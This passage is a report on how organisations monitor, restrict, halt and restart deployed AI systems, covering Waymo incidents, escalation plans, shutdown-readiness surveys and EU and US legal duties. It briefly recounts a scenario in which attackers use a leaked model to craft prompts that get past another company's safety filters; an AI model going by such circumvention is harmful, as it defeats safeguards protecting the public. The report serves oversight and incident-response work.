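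While they lasted, the freeway restrictions removed the danger of cars driving into freeway construction zones, but they did not make the cars any better at recognising those zones. Waymo's software update was supposed to do that, and the autumn incidents show that it did not fully succeed. The update may still have helped. Waymo reported 13 incidents in April and May and 11 between October 1 and November 9, but nobody can tell whether the rate fell without knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove in each period.

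Fixes for other faults have had similar trouble. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a federal inquiry into Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses. In late 2025 Waymo released a software update to prevent this, but most of the violations happened after the company said the update was in place. An organisation that lifts a restriction because it has installed a repair needs evidence from use, as well as from testing, that the repair works.

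An operator can get that evidence by loosening a restriction in stages. Jönsson and colleagues recommend that organisations introduce a new system step by step and set thresholds in advance for moving to the next step. The same method would suit lifting a restriction. A taxi company might reopen one freeway to cars with specialists aboard, then to empty cars, then to cars with passengers, and go back a step whenever a car enters a closed lane. This takes longer, but a failed repair would show up on one road instead of in five metropolitan areas.

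Restrictions can also move risk elsewhere. A taxi barred from the freeway will often make the same trip on city streets, where it meets more junctions and pedestrians. That may well be better than driving at speed towards construction workers, but the company should watch for a rise in incidents on those streets.

### When gradual tightening fails

An operator who tightens a system one step at a time has to wait to see whether each step has worked. Suppose one in every 1,000 of the shop's conversations goes badly wrong, which is about one a day, and the shop changes a setting that halves the rate. The shop would learn almost nothing from the first day, but over two weeks it would expect seven bad cases instead of 14. At the old rate, chance would produce seven or fewer only about 3% of the time, so seven would be reasonable evidence that the change had helped. By then another seven customers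 would have suffered, and if half the original rate was still too high, the shop would have to change another setting and wait again. This delay may be tolerable when the failures are late refunds, but not when they are wrong doses of medicine.

Some harm happens too fast for any person to respond. If a bug makes the refund agent repeat a $60 payment every second, it will pay out $216,000 in an hour. A daily cap of $10,000 in the payment system would stop it in less than three minutes, whether or not anyone was watching. O'Brien and colleagues recommend automatic restrictions for failures this rapid, and manual ones for problems that the automatic rules miss or that need careful thought. They give the example of instructions for making a pathogen, which a filter has to block before they reach the user because nobody can take them back afterwards. Deployers likewise need automatic limits on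 actions they cannot undo, such as deleting records or sending money abroad.

When staff do not know the cause of a fault, they cannot tell which setting to tighten. Waymo's restriction in Phoenix was a reasonable response to a specific problem there, but it could not prevent a different kind of incident in the Bay Area a month later. Until an organisation understands a fault, it is usually wiser to restrict the system widely and relax the limits as it learns more, because a narrow restriction relies on a guess about where the fault will appear next. If the organisation cannot find a restriction that safely contains the fault, it has to halt the system.

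Other faults cannot be fixed with the available settings. If a failed data feed makes very sick patients look healthy, their scores may fall below those of patients who really are healthy, and no threshold will separate the two groups. A rate limit also leaves the underlying fault in place. Halving the number of refunds the agent may pay each day halves the number of wrong ones, but the same share still goes to the wrong people, and honest customers wait longer. Before changing a setting, staff can work out how many of the past errors the change would have prevented. If it would have prevented almost none, the organisation will appear to be acting without fixing the fault.

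People who deliberately misuse a system may also get around a partial restriction. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company whose filters have kept a powerful model safe for six months, until attackers use another firm's leaked model to write prompts that get past them. The company considers limiting the service to trusted customers, but concludes that the attackers could break into those customers' accounts, so it withdraws the model completely until it has stronger filters.

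A developer cannot restrict a model once its weights are public, because anyone with a copy can run it on their own computers, remove its filters and send it as many prompts as they like. O'Brien and colleagues therefore limit their proposal to models that people use through a service the developer controls, and describe the restrictions as largely unenforceable for the rest. A deployer that runs a public model can still restrict its own copy through thresholds, permissions and caps. It does not face sudden restrictions by the developer, but it has to notice faults itself because the developer cannot switch off a dangerous feature for it.

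## Who can order a restriction or a halt, and how is the decision made?

A hospital may be able to switch off a faulty alert but still leave it running all night because the only person authorised to turn it off is asleep. Organisations therefore need to decide in advance who may restrict or halt a system, on what evidence, and what will do its work in the meantime.

O'Brien and colleagues adapted a US government guide to computer security incidents into four stages: preparation, monitoring, execution and follow-up. The stages suit deployers as well as developers.

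### Preparation

Suppose a hospital's deterioration model normally sends nurses 20 pages a day. One Saturday night, the laboratory starts using a new machine that gives higher but still plausible readings for one blood test. No input check fails, but the model now rates stable patients as ill.

The hospital first needs an inventory of its systems, listing each one's version, vendor, inputs and owner. Without it, nobody can quickly tell which other models use the same blood test. The owner is a named person who has to make sure that monitoring happens and the plan stays up to date. The College of Policing's *Ongoing monitoring*, which is guidance for British police forces, recommends appointing a product manager to watch for drift and for changes in suppliers' upgrades. It also advises forces to work out how stopping one system would affect others.

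Next come the triggers. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for mild responses and a high one for drastic responses. The hospital might agree on these:

| Measured condition | Required response | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages 25% above baseline for a week | Find the cause | Model's owner | Five working days |
| More than eight pages in two hours | Check the data and decide whether to halt | Specialist on call | 30 minutes |
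| Over 10% of results for any test outside the possible range | Suspend pages and alert the specialist | Software | Immediately |
| Serious harm after a wrong or missing page | Decide whether the model may keep running | Medical director | 24 hours |

If pages arrived independently at the usual rate, chance alone would produce more than eight in a two-hour period about once in four years. Real pages probably cluster, for instance when several patients arrive from one accident, so the hospital should expect false alarms more often than that.

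The last two columns of the table are the start of an escalation path, the order in which a problem passes to more senior people. The path also has to show who takes over when someone cannot be reached. The specialist on call needs written permission to halt the pages without further approval, and access to the control that halts them.

The fallback here is an older warning score and more frequent rounds. The hospital can test it by running one ward without pages for a shift, with extra staff present. O'Brien and colleagues also recommend training staff for faults nobody has foreseen, and updating the plan when people change jobs, since the first person on the contact list may otherwise be someone who has left.

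### From the alarm to the restart

By 2 a.m. the model has sent nine pages in two hours, and the specialist's phone rings. The specialist must first decide whether this is a real incident, a false alarm, or a harmless event with a known cause, such as a planned test, which are the categories O'Brien and colleagues distinguish. All nine patients had the same blood test after midnight, and the nurses found that none of them was deteriorating, so this looks like a real fault.

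In the execution stage, the specialist first contains the problem by suspending the pages, which takes a minute, because correcting the readings may take until Monday. The specialist tells the charge nurses first, because they have to start the extra rounds, and then the doctors, the laboratory and the vendor. O'Brien and colleagues similarly advise developers to contact safety-critical customers first.

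They also describe an imagined emergency in which a model begins giving answers unrelated to users' questions between 1 and 2 a.m. When unsatisfactory ratings reach 3%, software closes the service to all but essential customers. The security team concludes that someone has hacked the service. The chief executive and head of security are asleep, so the team's leader consults the plan and shuts the model down without asking anyone.

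This story shows how a trigger can react late. People saw only about a tenth of the faulty answers because other software used the rest. If the 3% was a share of all answers, the limit took effect only when about 30% of answers were wrong.

Follow-up begins with preserving the evidence, because if the specialist's first repair overwrites the night's data, nobody can check the explanation later. NIST's *Manage*, part of the playbook for the agency's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, advises organisations to keep material for technical, regulatory and legal review, find the root cause and set criteria for restarting. O'Brien and colleagues add that organisations should use the review to ask why they had not foreseen the problem.

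Before restarting the pages, the hospital might require a correction for the new machine, a re-run of Saturday night's data that gives a normal number of pages, and three days of silent running. The medical director then signs the approval. A vendor that has promised customers 99.9% uptime may be under pressure to restart a dangerous model, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend contract exceptions that remove that pressure.

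Sometimes a system should not be returned to service. NIST lists conditions that may justify bypassing or deactivating a system, including when the risk exceeds the organisation's tolerance and when the organisation cannot make a repair or reduce an approaching danger in time. The framework, which NIST is revising, leaves each organisation to set its own tolerance, so a hospital that has not written one down has no agreed point at which to stop using a system.

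### Operators, risk managers and auditors

Banks commonly divide responsibility for risk among three groups, an arrangement called the three lines model. The first line is the people who run a product and deal with its risks every day. The second line is the risk managers and compliance staff, who set rules and check whether the first line's precautions work. The third line is the internal auditors, who check the work of the other two and report to the board independently of management.

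Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, applies the three-lines model to AI companies. Big technology companies typically already have internal auditors, but Schuett finds that these auditors often neglect the risks AI poses to society. Schuett proposes making some of them responsible for AI instead of setting up a separate team.

In the hospital, the specialist on call and the model's owner belong to the first line, and they need the power to halt the model because they will usually learn of a fault first. The patient-safety team, in the second line, should be able to order a halt even if the owner resists, since the owner may have spent two years promoting the model. An auditor would ask when staff last tested the fallback and whether anyone responded within 30 minutes each time the two-hour trigger went off.

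Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) acknowledges that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on whether the auditors can recognise bad practice. Internal audit is also no help in an emergency, though an annual audit may find that the on-call list is out of date.

Many organisations also have an AI committee, with members from technical, legal and operational departments. It can approve new systems, agree on triggers and decide whether a halted system may restart. The College of Policing advises forces to retest any system that breaches a threshold and send it back to their ethics committee.

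A committee that meets monthly will take up a fault about two weeks after its discovery, on average, but Waymo's safety committee met the day after the freeway incidents of May 2026. A committee can therefore handle urgent cases if its members can meet at short notice, though someone still has to be able to act before the meeting.

Schuett suggests that bodies such as Microsoft's Aether Committee could take on some of the third line's work. This suits a committee that only advises, because one that approved a system would be auditing its own decision.

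### One person or many?

When several people share responsibility, each may assume that someone else will act, but giving it to one person makes the organisation depend on that person's availability and courage. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a clear owner for the whole process, but they also point to industries in which many people can stop the work. On Toyota's production line, any worker could pause production by pulling the Andon cord. Amazon similarly let its customer service agents withdraw a product after reports of defects.

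Giving more people the power to halt a system helps, up to a point. Suppose ten employees each have that power. In a given month, each has a 2% chance of halting the system needlessly and, if there is a real fault, a 30% chance of noticing it and halting the system. If they act independently, the results are as follows.

| Rule | Chance of a needless halt in a month | Chance of halting for a real fault |
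|---|---|---|
| One named person decides | 2% | 30% |
| Any one of the ten can halt | 18% | 97% |
| Any two of the ten must agree | 2% | 85% |

Requiring two people to approve a halt is less reliable than it looks, because employees are rarely independent. They talk to each other, see the same dashboard and may all wait for the most senior person to speak. Finding a second person also takes time, so the rule works better in a daytime office than on a night shift. Where a needless halt causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, letting anyone stop the system makes more sense.

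The power to restart a system can be limited to fewer people than the power to halt it. O'Brien and colleagues describe Covid-19 vaccine trials in which either the company or an independent safety board could pause a trial after a participant fell ill. To resume one trial, AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in several countries. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this process can be cumbersome. A deployer can still copy the basic design by letting several people halt a system, making one person answerable for the process and having someone else approve the restart.

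One person at the top can remain accountable even when many people can act. The College of Policing holds chief constables responsible for the systems they buy and authorise, but it also requires each force to specify who makes decisions in each setting where it uses those systems.

### How prepared are organisations?

ISACA (2026), an international association for professionals in IT audit, security, privacy and related fields, polled more than 3,400 of them. 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system because of a security incident, 32% thought they could do it within an hour, and 7% said it would take longer. Among ISACA's 681 European respondents, polled in February 2026, 59% did not know and 21% said they could do it within half an hour.

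Documented procedures were also uncommon. In ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*, only 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding an AI system and tested it regularly. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Adoption Outpaces Safety Policies, Leaving Organizations Exposed to Cyber Risk* puts the share with any such process at 20%, but it is unclear whether that includes the 12%. According to ISACA, 39% did not know whether their organisation had one.

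The survey's respondents chose to take part, so they are not a random sample, and several may work for the same employer. ISACA also sells training in AI security and audit, so it benefits from publicising a gap. Most importantly, respondents who don't know how quickly a system can be halted may have colleagues who can halt it. A privacy officer may have no idea, for example, while an engineer in the same organisation could do it in two minutes. But the engineer can help only if the person who notices the fault knows whom to call.

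Believing that a system can be halted quickly doesn't show that it can be. While 32% of respondents believed they could halt a system within an hour, only 12% had a regularly tested process, so at least 20% were confident without one. An hour can also be too long. O'Brien and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in less than an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. Delay matters most where nobody checks the system's actions beforehand, and only 36% of ISACA's respondents said that people approve most AI-generated actions before they happen.

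A separate ISACA survey of more than 1,800 security professionals suggests that few organisations rehearse their response to AI incidents. *Adopted, Not Rehearsed* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 64% had held no exercise for an AI incident, 8% held them regularly and another 17% included AI in broader security exercises. *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that only 3% had mature, formal instructions for such incidents, though that figure may cover only European respondents.

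The exercises dealt with leaks of sensitive data, AI-assisted fraud and misuse by employees. A team could rehearse all of these and still be unprepared for a model that has become inaccurate, because that fault involves no attacker and may develop over months.

Organizations that have a plan may still not be ready to carry it out. TechTarget's *The incident response mistake 73% of leaders make* describes a survey of 600 senior security decision-makers by Sygnia, a company that sells incident response services. Almost all (99%) had a formal plan for cyberattacks, yet 73% said they would not be fully ready to use it if a major attack came the next day. They most often lacked a rehearsed escalation path and advance agreement on who had the authority to make decisions.

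### Why organisations hesitate

Even a well-prepared organisation may be reluctant to halt a system, because it loses revenue while the system is off and its customers may move to a competitor. O'Brien and colleagues worry that cautious companies will bear the cost of stopping and lose customers to careless ones.

Dependence on a system makes this worse over time. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days, when hardly anyone had come to rely on either. A hospital that has used an alert for three years may have reduced its routine rounds, so switching the alert off would leave patients less protected than before the hospital bought it.

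The cost of a false alarm can be weighed against the harm of waiting. Suppose a bank suspects that its fraud model is freezing innocent customers' accounts. Halting the model for an hour while staff investigate would let through $20,000 of fraud. If the fault is real, leaving the model on for that hour would do $200,000 of harm. The bank should halt it if the chance of a real fault is above a certain level:

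minimum chance = cost of halting / harm from a real fault = 20,000 / 200,000 = 10%

But most of the harm falls on customers. If the bank bears only $40,000 of it, the same calculation for the bank alone gives 50%. When the chance of a fault is between 10% and 50%, the bank has a financial reason to keep running a model it ought to halt.

Employees face a similar imbalance, because a person who halts a system needlessly is easy to identify, whereas the blame for waiting is spread across the team, the vendor and the software. In ISACA's poll, 28% expected the board or executives to be ultimately responsible for serious harm from AI, 18% named the head of information or technology, 13% named the head of information security, and 20% did not know. Employees who are unsure who would be blamed have good reason to wait for instructions.

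An organisation can reduce these pressures by having a good fallback, which makes a halt less disruptive, and by promising not to punish reasonable false alarms, which protects the person on call. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that developers pool their losses, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs, so that a company required to withdraw a model does not bear the whole cost. The pool would need rules to stop members from taking more risks because others would pay.

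### Triggers that bind and the case for judgement

These incentives are the main argument for binding triggers. People who set a limit in advance, with no money at stake that day, can think more clearly about it than a manager who has to give up a weekend's sales to enforce it. The manager can easily find a reason why this case is different. A binding rule also saves time, and an auditor can check whether staff followed it. Nuclear reactors and stock exchanges use automatic shutdowns for failures that happen too fast for people to discuss.

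However, a trigger is only as reliable as the measurement it uses. A rule that halted the model whenever pages doubled would remove the warnings in a bad influenza season, when the hospital most needed them. NIST notes that performance inconsistent with a system's intended use does not always increase risk. Staff may also learn to keep the measured number just below the limit.

Much of this disagreement disappears if a trigger can require something less drastic than a halt. The hospital's two-hour trigger requires the specialist to look at the data within 30 minutes but leaves the decision open. A stricter version would suspend the pages after 30 minutes unless the specialist recorded a reason to continue. The default would then favour caution, but the specialist could still keep the warnings on during an influenza outbreak.

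The choice between an automatic halt and a compulsory review should depend on whether a needless halt or a late one is harder to undo. An automatic halt suits a payment agent, because customers can wait a few hours for a refund but the shop may never recover money sent to the wrong people. A compulsory review is usually safer for a hospital warning system, where a halt can itself lead to deaths. In both cases, staff should be allowed to stop the system before it reaches the limit, but once it does, they should have to carry out the halt or review.

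A record of overrides helps an organisation check its managers' judgement. If managers overrode the same trigger 11 times in a year and were right each time, the limit is probably too low. If three of those overrides had instead led to harm, the organisation would have evidence for making the rule stricter.

### What outsiders can do

Most people outside an organisation cannot switch its systems off, but they can supply evidence it lacks or give it more reason to act. A business that buys a system has the most direct power among outsiders because it can stop using it. NIST advises organisations to plan for failures in third-party systems and to retire those that exceed their risk tolerance. A buyer's threat to leave is weaker if it has no alternative, so the best time to ask for fault notices and refunds is before signing the contract.

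People affected by a system's decisions often have no contract with anyone involved. A rejected job applicant may not know that a model was used. NIST recommends ways for affected groups to give feedback, and procedures for appealing and overriding decisions. A successful appeal corrects one decision, but tracking how many succeed can also reveal a wider fault. If a bank normally reverses 5% of the loan refusals that applicants appeal and the share rises to 20%, it should examine the model as well as the individual cases. The people who appeal are not typical of everyone refused, so the change in the share is more informative than its level.

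Staff outside the team that runs a system may notice a problem first, as the nurses at Michigan did in 2020. The College of Policing advises forces to give users of AI a way to raise concerns, and to have a process for escalating complaints from inside and outside the force. If a report goes only to the system's owner, the owner may not pass it on, so staff also need a way to report to the risk managers or auditors.

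Journalists can connect cases when each victim knows only their own. O'Brien and colleagues count news reports among the sources a developer should monitor. But journalists usually begin reporting after the harm has occurred, and they are more likely to pursue a dramatic failure than a slow decline in accuracy.

Cloud companies can cut off a model running on their machines, even if its developer has lost control of it. O'Brien and colleagues propose that these companies agree on emergency plans with developers and have a direct line to law enforcement. The cloud companies may find it hard to tell which customer is running the dangerous model, and cutting off the wrong customer could stop a hospital's software.

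Courts can order an organisation to stop using a system, pay compensation, or hand over records that customers and journalists could not obtain. A case can take years, and whoever brings it needs money and evidence. Its chances depend on what the law requires of the organisation. The prospect of a lawsuit can still change behaviour earlier, because a manager who ignored a written trigger may have to explain why under oath.

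## What does the law require of those who supply and use these systems?

The European Union's AI Act sets duties to monitor and stop AI systems across many industries. The United States has no federal equivalent, so an American organisation's duties depend on whether it is, for example, a bank, a stockbroker, a maker of medical software or a government agency.

### The European chain of duties

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, attaches many of its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as sorting job applicants, scoring people's credit and ranking emergency calls. Annex I adds systems that are part of products already subject to EU safety law, including many medical devices. Under the Act, the developer is usually the company that sells the system under its own name.

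Article 14 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's current text, requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them in use. Those people must be able to notice malfunctions, disregard or reverse an output, and interrupt the system through a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The article doesn't expressly require any setting between running and stopping, such as an adjustable threshold, so a hospital that wants one has to ask for it in the contract.

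Article 26 requires deployers to follow a system's instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system according to those instructions and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that the system may present a risk even when staff use it as instructed, they must suspend use and inform the developer or distributor and the national authority without undue delay. *Operation and Monitoring of an AI System*, a training text on EU data protection, is wrong to state that the Act doesn't oblige deployers to take measures themselves, because suspending a system is such a measure.

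The Act takes its meaning of "risk" from EU product law, where the term means a danger to health, safety or rights beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. An occasional wrong output would therefore not oblige a deployer to suspend a system, although there is no numerical threshold for when suspension becomes mandatory.

The deployer's duties have some practical weaknesses. If the developer's instructions say little about monitoring, the deployer may check very little and still comply. Six months of logs may be too short for a hiring tool whose mistakes are discovered after a year, although the article calls for a longer period where the system's purpose makes one appropriate. The article also requires the deployer to suspend use without requiring a fallback.

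Developers have to keep watching a system after they sell it. Under Article 72, they must collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, including data from deployers, and write a plan for doing so. Under Article 20, a developer with reason to think its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell its distributors and, where applicable, deployers.

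### One fault, from the control room to the regulator

Suppose a company first sells a system for ranking emergency calls in January 2028, and an ambulance service buys it. In March, after an update, the system starts to rate chest pain as less urgent when the caller has a strong regional accent. A dispatcher finds two such calls at the bottom of the queue. Managers compare the rankings with what the crews found and conclude that the system may be dangerous even though the dispatchers used it correctly. They must suspend it and inform the developer and the authority, and the dispatchers go back to ranking calls by hand.

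On Tuesday the service learns that one of the callers died after a long wait. A death that an AI system contributed to is a "serious incident", so the service must immediately inform the developer, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. If the service cannot reach the developer, it takes over the developer's reporting duties. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, a law firm's account of the Commission's draft guidance on incidents, treats a developer as unreachable if it has not answered within 24 hours.

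The developer must report as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the harm. If someone has died, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. *Article 73*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also sets final deadlines, counted from the day the developer or, where applicable, the deployer learns of the incident.

| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
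| Widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

The developer therefore has until Friday of the following week to submit its first report, which may be incomplete. It must investigate, but it has to inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could obscure the cause. If 30 other ambulance services run the same version, the developer's warning to them may prevent more deaths than anything the first service can do.

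The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. Under Article 79, it evaluates any system it has sufficient reason to consider a risk. If it finds a breach, it must require the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall the system within no more than 15 working days. If the company does not, the authority must restrict or prohibit the system on its national market, or have it withdrawn or recalled. Other EU countries and the Commission then have three months to object.

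If everyone took the maximum time, the report (10 days), the authority's first measures (seven days) and the correction (three weeks) would take more than five weeks in total, not counting the evaluation. In the meantime, callers depend on the ambulance service to suspend the system and on the developer to warn its other customers.

To find out whether the fault affected one ethnic group more than others, the service might need data that EU privacy law normally restricts. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lets deployers use such data to detect and correct bias, though it does not require them to look for bias. They may use the data only if other data would not be enough and they follow strict safeguards.

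For some systems, the Commission's AI Office takes the place of the national authority. The Omnibus gives it sole responsibility for most systems built by the developer of the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office can inspect premises, order a company to comply and have a system withdrawn. To enforce an order, it can charge a company up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. Most separate businesses that use these systems remain under national supervision.

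### When the European duties begin

The duties that Articles 14, 20 and 26 set for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for Annex I products. A hospital's deterioration model that counts as a medical device would normally fall under the 2028 date.

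According to the Omnibus, compliance was more expensive than expected because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up their authorities. Companies would struggle to prove that they meet standards that have not been written. But the delay leaves people who apply for jobs or loans without these protections for another 16 months. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is also not due until September 2, 2027, only three months before the first deadline.

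The Omnibus did not postpone Articles 72, 73 and 79 of the Act, which have applied since August 2, 2026. However, it did postpone the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so monitoring by developers and incident reporting will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. Authorities can already use Article 79 against a dangerous system that breaches a part of the Act now in force, such as its list of banned practices.

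Many older systems will stay outside the high-risk rules even after those dates. A developer that lawfully sells even one unit before the relevant deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whatever their age. The exemption spares companies from rebuilding products that work, but it also gives them a reason not to redesign an ageing model to correct its drift, since the redesign could bring it under the Act.

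The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, partly fills the gap because it already applies to any system that processes personal data. *Operation and Monitoring of an AI System* gives the example of a model whose accuracy declines in use. The organisation responsible for the data must then protect the people affected, for instance by improving the model or removing it from critical applications. However, the GDPR lets organisations weigh the cost of a measure against the risk, and it doesn't provide the AI Act's system of warnings between developers and deployers.

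### American banks

For 15 years, US bank supervisors relied on SR 11-7, guidance that told banks how to test and monitor their models. On April 17, 2026, the three main federal banking agencies replaced it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes good monitoring as a regular check on whether a model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change. If results fall outside the limits it has set, a bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. The same principles apply to vendors' models, even when the vendor keeps the code secret.

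The guidance contains no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act if poor control of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. Their general powers include ordering a bank to stop. Ordinarily, the bank itself decides whether to restrict a model.

The guidance also excludes text-generating models and AI agents, on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the version issued by the OCC, which supervises national banks, promised a public request for information about them. A later OCC document, OCC (2026), gives examiners a framework for what it calls "Super Intelligence", including agents, in work such as lending, payments and fraud detection. The framework covers human control and performance monitoring, and sorts uses into illustrative risk tiers.

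State attorneys general want Congress to go further, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026). By contrast, *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argues that examiners already have some of the tools they need. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism of banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that banking regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks.

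### Stockbrokers

Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), adopted in 2010, is much stricter. It applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or similar trading system, or that let customers do so. It covers every order, whether a person, a simple program or a machine-learning model produced it.

The broker must set credit or capital limits in advance, and its systems must reject any order that would exceed them. They must also reject apparent duplicates and orders whose price or size looks like a mistake. The broker must manage these controls itself, review them at least once a year and have its chief executive certify them.

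Suppose a customer has a limit of $10 million, and a fault makes its trading model send 100 orders a second, each for $50,000. After 200 orders, or two seconds, the customer reaches the limit, and the broker's software rejects the next order even if nobody has noticed the fault. The rule does not require the broker to find out what caused the fault. A model that loses money slowly within its limits could also keep trading.

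The SEC lets brokers choose their own limits, so a careless broker could set them too high. The SEC can punish that afterwards. In 2013 it fined Knight Capital $12 million over controls that had failed to stop runaway trading the year before. An exchange can also block a broker's orders while a problem is still happening.

### Medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to review a significant change to a medical device before the manufacturer releases it. This is awkward for machine-learning devices, whose manufacturers may want to retrain the model several times a year. A 2022 law lets the FDA approve changes in advance through a "predetermined change control plan", in which the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what results each must achieve.

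For example, a plan might allow a company to retrain a model that detects strokes on brain scans, provided that the new version catches at least 90% of strokes in a fixed set of test cases. If the new version catches 92% and meets the plan's other conditions, the company can release it without another application. If it catches 88%, the company has to keep the old version or seek separate approval. The 90% limit applies only to updates, so if the version already in hospitals slips to 88% because hospitals have bought new scanners, the plan does not automatically take it out of use.

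The manufacturer must investigate complaints and report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries connected with devices, but the FDA does not generally require them to measure a model's accuracy on their own patients. If a device would probably cause death or serious harm, the FDA can order the manufacturer to stop distributing it and to tell hospitals and doctors to stop using it. It can then require a recall.

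### Federal agencies

In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21 on how federal agencies may use AI. Its strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An example would be a model that an agency uses to decide who receives a disability benefit.

The memorandum gave agencies a year to put minimum practices in place for these systems. The practices include testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, training for operators, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. Where practicable, the system also needs a fail-safe that limits serious harm. An agency must stop using a system that does not comply until it does.

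The agency makes that judgement about its own system. Its chief AI officer can also waive a practice in writing if following it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The agency must report each waiver to OMB and publish a summary of it. The memorandum does not cover national security systems.

### A number, a judgement or an order

The regimes differ most in what obliges an organisation to stop.

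| Regime | Who must monitor | What must be limited | What the stop rests on | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (high-risk) | Developer and deployer | Systems that present a risk or breach the Act | Judgement first, then an outside order | Deployer, developer, national authority or AI Office |
| US bank guidance | The bank, though only as good practice | Models that perform badly, by the bank's own measure | Judgement | The bank; its supervisor if a practice is unsafe or unlawful |
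| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | Broker | Orders above set limits | A number | The broker, through automatic controls; an exchange |
| FDA change plans | Manufacturer | Updates that fail the plan's tests | A number for updates, an outside order for devices in use | Manufacturer or FDA |
| OMB M-25-21 | Federal agency | High-impact systems that do not meet the minimum practices | Judgement | The agency |

A numerical limit suits trading because software can check an order's size before sending it. Nobody can check a single hiring recommendation for discrimination this way, because a pattern of discrimination appears only across many applicants. A law that set one acceptable error rate for every high-risk system would be too strict for some uses and too lax for others.

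Duties that depend on judgement are harder to enforce. To show that a European deployer should have suspended a system, an authority must establish that the deployer had reason to suspect a risk. If the deployer wrote down a trigger for suspension and then ignored it, that record is strong evidence against it, which could tempt other deployers to write nothing down. The separate duty to monitor reduces that temptation, but only if authorities check whether deployers are monitoring.

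A regulator's order to restrict a system does not depend on the company's willingness to lose revenue. In November 2026, for instance, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways before the company paused freeway rides nationwide. But a regulator has to learn of the problem first, and it often learns from the company. The AI Act's combination of a deployer's duty to suspend use and an authority's power to intervene is therefore sensible in principle, though it has not yet been properly tested with high-risk systems.

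### Relief for small organisations

Europe's easing of its requirements mostly helps small developers. The Omnibus lets small and medium-sized firms (broadly, those with fewer than 250 employees) and "small mid-caps" (fewer than 750) use a simplified form for their technical documentation. Both groups can scale their quality management to their size, and independent small and medium-sized firms may follow a simpler version of some parts of quality management.

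Maximum fines are also lower for these smaller firms. For most breaches of the high-risk duties, the limit is normally €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For these firms it is whichever is lower, so a company with a turnover of €20 million would risk at most €600,000.

Small deployers get less relief. They benefit from the lower fines, and the Omnibus softened the duty to train staff in AI for organisations of every size, partly because of the burden on small ones. But Article 26 has no exemption for size, so a clinic with ten employees that uses a high-risk system must monitor it, keep its logs and suspend its use when necessary, just as a large hospital must.

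The US bank guidance generally leaves banks with less than $30 billion in assets to their own risk management, unless they have unusually many or complex models or do more than traditional community banking. The OCC had already told community banks that they need not validate their models every year. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, received their own AI guide in September 2026. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the guide lists questions examiners may ask, documents they may request and tiers of risk.

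The SEC's trading rule does not exempt small brokers with market access, although they can adapt the controls to their business. The FDA charges small manufacturers lower fees, and doctors' offices do not have hospitals' reporting duties. OMB excuses smaller federal agencies from setting up an AI governance board or publishing an AI strategy, but they must still follow the minimum practices for high-impact systems.

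The case for relief for small organisations is that many compliance costs are as high for them as for large ones. If documentation costs €100,000, that is 5% of annual revenue for a firm with revenue of €2 million and 0.01% for a firm with revenue of €1 billion. Strict rules could drive small developers out of the market and leave deployers with fewer vendors to choose from. A small bank with two simple models also has less to monitor than a large bank with hundreds.

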